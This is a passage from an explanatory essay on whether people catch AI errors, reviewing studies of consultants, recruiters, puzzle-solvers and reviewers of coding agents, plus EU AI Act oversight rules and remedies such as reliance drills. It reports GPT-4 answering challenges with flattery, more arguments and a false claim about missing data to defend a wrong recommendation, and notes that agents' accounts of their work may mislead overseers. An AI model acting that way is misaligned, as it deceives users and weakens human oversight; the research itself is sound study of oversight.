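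- "Cyborgs" (60%) worked with GPT-4 throughout, breaking the case into parts, questioning its output and asking it to check its work.
- "Self-automators" (27%) handed over the whole case and changed little or nothing in the result.
- "Centaurs" (14%) kept control of the analysis and used GPT-4 for specific jobs. One asked for the formula for a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*.

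Centaurs were the most accurate, which fits the idea that people do better when they keep doing the analysis themselves. But the consultants chose their own styles, so some may have worked like centaurs because they already had the right answer. A consultant who had spotted the clue in the notes had little reason to ask GPT-4 for anything except a formula or some editing, and her log would then look like a centaur's. Researchers would have to assign people to work like centaurs to find out whether it improves accuracy.

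The logs show that simple copying can't explain all the errors. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard reports that 44% of self-automators, about 29 people, accepted GPT-4's output without any changes. About 85 of the 244 consultants recommended the wrong brand. Even if every self-automator was among them, at least 19 of the wrong answers came from people who had engaged more with the AI. Some of those people would also have failed without AI. But Candelon and colleagues describe cyborgs who asked GPT-4 to check its work and were then convinced by its justification of a wrong answer.

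*GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025) examines these attempts at checking. According to Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, Randazzo, Dell'Acqua and colleagues followed 72 BCG consultants who questioned GPT-4's output on a brand case, and logged 4,339 prompts. When a consultant pushed back, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support its original recommendation. Further challenges brought apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, then a wider mix of arguments, but the conclusion stayed the same. In one reply, GPT-4 apologised for the confusion and claimed that the consultant had not supplied any financial data.

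This is a problem for Dell'Acqua's 2022 model, where anyone who makes the effort to check gets the right answer. These consultants made that effort and could still end up with more reasons to believe a mistake. Asking the AI to review its own answer is the easiest check, but it isn't independent, because the same model produces the second reply with the first answer in its context. A consultant who reopened the interview notes would have had a better chance of catching the mistake.

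It is much less clear how many people GPT-4's replies misled. The study describes what happened after consultants challenged the model, but they chose whether and how hard to challenge it, so those who kept pushing may have been the ones with the strongest doubts. Hila Lifshitz, one of its authors, told Walsh that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". That claim goes far beyond evidence from 72 people and one model, especially since most consultants with GPT-4 solved the brand case.

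Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that GPT-4 is an old model and that it merely imitated how people respond when asked to validate their answers. He also doubts that the case has a single correct answer. This last objection is the easiest to answer, because 84.5% of consultants working without AI chose the same brand. The company had three brands, according to Walsh in *3 ways to use AI*, so random guessing would have been right a third of the time. The simpler explanation for the agreement is that the notes supported that brand, though the consultants could all share a mistaken idea from their training.

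### Does this still apply to newer models?

Downes's point about the age of the model matters more. GPT-4 is more than three years old, and a current model might well notice the clue in the interview notes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that the release of a new model can move any given task inside the frontier. The 60% and 70.6% are therefore results for people working with GPT-4, not a sound basis for predicting how consultants would do on the same case today.

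The frontier has moved a long way but is still uneven. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) find in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that AI passed human expert baselines on a growing set of well-specified tasks between 2023 and 2026, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. They argue that people kept a decisive advantage in reliability over long tasks and in knowing the limits of their own knowledge.

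The second of these matters for over-reliance because a user of an AI that is equally fluent when right and when wrong, unlike the recruiter in the 2022 model, can't tell where to look for errors. If the AI's errors also become rarer, she gets fewer chances to learn where they occur. The consulting experiment can't show whether people miss a larger share of the errors that remain, because it used only one AI model.

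### When the AI is a teammate

In *Super Mario Meets AI* (2025), Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski found another way a good AI can make a group perform worse. They replaced one member of some of their 110 two-person teams with an automated player, and team output fell. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al.) attributes the decline to coordination failures and less trust, and notes that the AI was better than people at the task itself.

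This result isn't evidence of over-reliance. The players had to coordinate their moves with a partner's in real time, rather than review recommendations that might be wrong, and a partner who plays well alone can still be hard to play with. Lower trust is also closer to the opposite of over-reliance. Organisations therefore can't tell how well a team will perform with an AI by testing the AI alone, even if everyone on the team is paying attention.

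*The Cybernetic Teammate*, the experiment at Procter & Gamble, is evidence on the other side. The version published in June 2026 covers 791 people, up from 776 in the 2025 working paper. Participants worked on real product problems for their own business units, and each pair combined a commercial and a research specialist. The AI was a tool built on GPT-4. Experts rated the quality of the proposals without knowing which group each came from.

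Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did about as well as two people without it. The benefit of AI for pairs is less certain, because the difference between pairs with and without it is not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

These results make it hard to argue that access to AI generally makes professionals' work worse. They provide little evidence about whether people catch its errors, because the experts rated the quality of product proposals, which have no answer key. Dell'Acqua et al. find that the gains came mainly from better ideas, not from choosing more accurately among them, so people still had to work out which proposals were good.

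## Can human overseers catch a capable AI's errors, and what helps them?

Dell'Acqua studies how firms can get good work from people who use AI, and the worst outcomes in his experiments are a wasted interview and bad advice to a chief executive. His papers don't cover AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, or the people who might have to stop one.

Other researchers have drawn wider conclusions. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, cite the consulting experiment as evidence that even the best AI makes mistakes a competent person would avoid, and also discuss hospitals, armies and nuclear command. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". If recruiters and consultants miss a good AI's errors, a person responsible for blocking an AI's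 dangerous actions may miss them too. Whether that makes human review worthless depends on how much harm the errors do and how many of them people catch.

### What a weak reviewer is worth

The joint-accuracy formula treats accepting a wrong output and overruling a right one as equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed error costs M and a false override costs R. Review then pays if

(1 − A)h × M > A × f × R,

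which means that M/R must exceed [A/(1 − A)] × (f/h).

Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time, and a reviewer catches half its errors (h = 0.5) but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct outputs (f = 0.02). In 10,000 decisions, she catches 50 of the AI's 100 errors and overrules 198 of its 9,900 correct outputs, so accuracy falls from 99% to about 97.5%. She still does more good than harm if a missed error costs more than about four times (198/50) as much as a false override. If it costs 100 times as much, her review saves the employer about half the cost of a false override per case, and the employer gains as long as checking a case costs less than that.

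Poor average results therefore don't settle whether human review is worthwhile when errors are rare and grave. But a weak reviewer is not a sufficient safeguard against such errors, because she still lets 50 errors through. Once a missed error does more than about 194 times as much harm as a false override, rejecting everything the AI proposes would be better than relying on her. Her catch rate may also be lower for the errors that matter most. If she catches only 5% of them, a missed error has to do about 40 times as much harm as a false override before her review is worthwhile.

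The harm from a missed error and from a false override differs most when the AI proposes an action and the reviewer can only allow or block it. Missing an error might then let the AI delete a company's records, while a false override causes a delay. In hiring, the harm can be the same. A recruiter can lose a good candidate by accepting the AI's wrong advice to reject her or by overruling its correct advice to interview her.

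### Experiments with wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people short puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong and the right one takes some thought. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer about half the time and the obvious but wrong one otherwise, with a confident explanation.

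People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They solved 45.8% of puzzles without AI, 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

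People adopted a wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where the chatbot offered one, but their accuracy on those puzzles was only 14 percentage points lower than without AI. On balance, about two-thirds of the wrong answers they adopted replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway, so adopting them was not over-reliance in the sense that matters here. Because the chatbot's right answers helped, people with access to an AI that was wrong half the time were still slightly more accurate overall than people without it (about 51% against 46%).

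People still caught few of the chatbot's errors. Across the three experiments, those who consulted it corrected 19.7% of its wrong answers and replaced another 7.1% with a different wrong answer. When they had 30 seconds per puzzle, they corrected only 6.2%, which suggests that overseers who have to work fast may catch few errors.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied whether people admit ignorance when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. In some conditions of the last three experiments, participants earned 10 cents for a right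 answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows how often participants declined across the experiments.

| Experiment | No AI, no pay | AI, no pay | No AI, pay | AI, pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | 36% | 6% | n/a | n/a |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | n/a | n/a |
| 2 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

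Without pay, access to AI lowered the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have got questions wrong that they would have answered correctly on their own. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the experiment that measured it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants didn't know that. When a wrong answer carries no penalty, someone who thinks the AI probably knows has little reason to decline. When money was at stake, answering made sense for anyone who thought they were more likely to be right than wrong, and average confidence among those with AI was 73.5. Answering was reasonable given their trust in the model, but they were mistaken to trust it on this kind of question.

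Both teams supplied wrong answers on purpose, so their results show how people respond to errors, not how often AI misleads them in ordinary use. Neither team compared a more accurate AI with a less accurate one, so the results also don't test Dell'Acqua's claim that people check less as AI improves. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers would become as rare if the advice were usually right.

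### Agents are harder to check

A recruiter reviews one recommendation at a time, but the user of an AI agent may have to approve some of the many steps in a task, such as searching files, writing code and running it. Mitchell and colleagues describe how these approvals lead to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying attention to what they approve. An agent can also produce plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them, and its account of its own work may be misleading.

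People might start approving everything because even rare mistaken refusals add up over a long task. If an agent asks for permission 50 times during a task and its user wrongly refuses 2% of harmless steps, she will block at least one harmless step in nearly two-thirds of tasks. The easiest way to avoid this is to say yes almost every time, but that also pushes the share of harmful steps she catches towards zero.

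Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight needs. They also warn of a feedback loop, since developers train models on human feedback, which could include careless approvals. Their position paper reports no new experiment, and some of the evidence they cite for the loss of skill comes from quite different tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot.

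Two studies of people reviewing agents' work give more direct evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that were not visible. When they missed the hidden defects, they were often still highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misread it, which trying harder would not necessarily have prevented.

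Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people using a long display of an agent's steps missed small but important errors, so they designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

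### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, which include tools for screening job applicants. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to

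- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

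Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum catch rate and doesn't explicitly require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. It mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, which was probably the bigger problem for the recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI. Making overseers aware of automation bias may also achieve little, since the earlier research on automation found that instructions don't prevent it.

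None of this applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a screening tool from 2026 without ever having to meet Article 14, as long as the tool's design doesn't change significantly.

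### Pay and feedback

A remedy can increase the share of AI errors people catch by helping them tell right outputs from wrong ones, or by making them reject more outputs whether right or wrong. Only an experiment that includes both right and wrong outputs can distinguish these two effects.

Shaw and Nave's third experiment did that. About half of its 450 participants got 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer. This half also learned right after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The rates below are for puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot.

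| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers overruled (f) | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected (h) | about 18% | 37.1% |

Both kinds of mistake became rarer, so this is the best evidence for any of the remedies here. A reviewer with the error rates in the first column would improve on an AI only if it was right less than about 59% of the time. With the rates in the second column, that threshold rises to about 83%. This is a large gain, but if the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reviewer would need far lower error rates to improve on an AI that is right 99% of the time.

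Shaw and Nave tested pay and feedback only together. Marcoccia and colleagues tested pay alone, and it raised correct answers among people with access to AI from around 10% to around 16%. People also asked the AI for advice less often. But nearly all the advice was wrong, so the drop could reflect general distrust of AI as easily as better judgment.

Financial incentives are easier to provide than feedback, which requires somebody to know the right answer soon after the decision. An employer may never learn how a rejected candidate would have done. People also learn less from feedback when errors are rare. Shaw and Nave's participants used an AI that was wrong about half the time, but someone who checks seven outputs from an AI that is right 99% of the time has a 93% chance of seeing no errors.

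### AI that keeps people engaged

Dell'Acqua suggests "custom AI", designed to keep users engaged, as an alternative to giving them a worse AI. People have more reason to check a worse AI, but they also have more errors to find. An AI that is right 75% of the time makes ten more errors per hundred cases than one that is right 85%, and users must make up for all ten before the weaker AI leaves them better off. In the recruiter experiment, users of the weaker AI did not clearly make more correct decisions than users of the stronger one.

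The experiment didn't test custom AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar measures for agents, including deliberate pauses, rotating reviewers and practice that preserves reviewers' skills. Each takes time, and a pause delays correct outputs as well as wrong ones. The interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built shows that making review easier or more engaging can raise reviewers' confidence without helping them catch more errors.

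### Confidence displays and answering first

If an AI shows how confident it is, people can save their effort for the cases where it is unsure. In Dell'Acqua's model, this prevents most of the loss. But Agarwal and colleagues traced participants' under-reliance on GPT-4o almost entirely to overrating their own information. Participants responded to the AI's probabilities about as strongly as they should have, so showing its confidence more clearly would do little to correct this.

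Displaying the AI's confidence also doesn't help people catch errors the AI makes confidently. It may make those errors harder to catch, because people put in less effort when the AI seems sure. The display needs reliable probabilities, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that these are harder to compute for language models than for older predictive systems. They also note that language models tend to sound confident by default.

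People could also reach their own answer before they see the AI's. Shaw recommends this when people want to protect their skills or critical thinking, according to Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*. A person with her own answer will at least notice when the AI disagrees. But Shaw and Nave didn't test this approach, and it would probably also increase false overrides. Marcoccia and colleagues cite older research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view when they would have done better to go halfway. Answering first also eliminates most of the potential time savings from using the AI.

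### Training

The prompting overview didn't help the consultants with the misleading case, but it taught them how to use the AI, not how to find its mistakes. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* who ran generic checks or misread the evidence might benefit from practice on the defects that coding agents produce. A general warning that AI makes mistakes is more likely to make people reject more of its output, whether or not it is correct.

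EU law now requires less training than it did. The AI Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The Digital Omnibus requires them only to take measures to support its development, partly because the stricter duty burdened small firms.

### Planted errors

Hunter and colleagues propose "reliance drills", in which an organisation secretly puts a mistake into an AI's output and sees whether the user notices. They compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. In their example, an AI drafts doctors' replies to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a deliberate medical error. If the doctor misses the error and tries to send the draft, the system blocks it and alerts her at once.

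Drills would give reviewers the feedback they usually lack when real errors are rare, and would measure their catch rate directly, though slowly. A doctor who reviews 50 drafts a day would meet about 12 planted errors a year, so if she caught half of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. A hospital could learn much more about its staff as a group.

A doctor who rejected every draft would pass every drill, so it would help to also record how often people reject drafts that contain no error. Hunter and colleagues recognise that drills could cause under-reliance, and suggest debriefing people afterwards. Drills could also make staff anxious, and a planted error could do real harm, which is why Hunter and colleagues would keep drills for nuclear command in a separate training environment.

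They outline a trial with at least 150 medical students but report no results, and published trials since then are not easy to find.

### Dividing the cases

An organisation can let the AI decide some cases alone and leave the rest to people. To work out which cases to automate, Agarwal and colleagues measured how often people decide correctly at each level of the AI's stated probability. People did worse than GPT-4o alone when it was confident, so the most accurate policy was to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones.

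They then tested this policy and four others in a second experiment, and the accuracy of each came within 1.6 percentage points of their prediction. Showing people the AI's assessment of the uncertain cases added almost nothing. The gain came from dividing the work, which stops people from wrongly overriding the AI in the automated cases but doesn't make them better at catching errors.

People may add less to accuracy as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would still send a substantial share of cases to people but would be barely more accurate than full automation.

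Those results depend on all mistakes being equally harmful and on the AI's probabilities being accurate. If the confident cases are automated, nobody catches the errors among them. When a missed error is much worse than a false override, people should check some of those cases too. The reviewer who catches half of the errors and wrongly overrules 2% of correct outputs is worth having even for outputs with a 99% chance of being right, if a missed error is more than four times as harmful as a false override and the benefit justifies her time.
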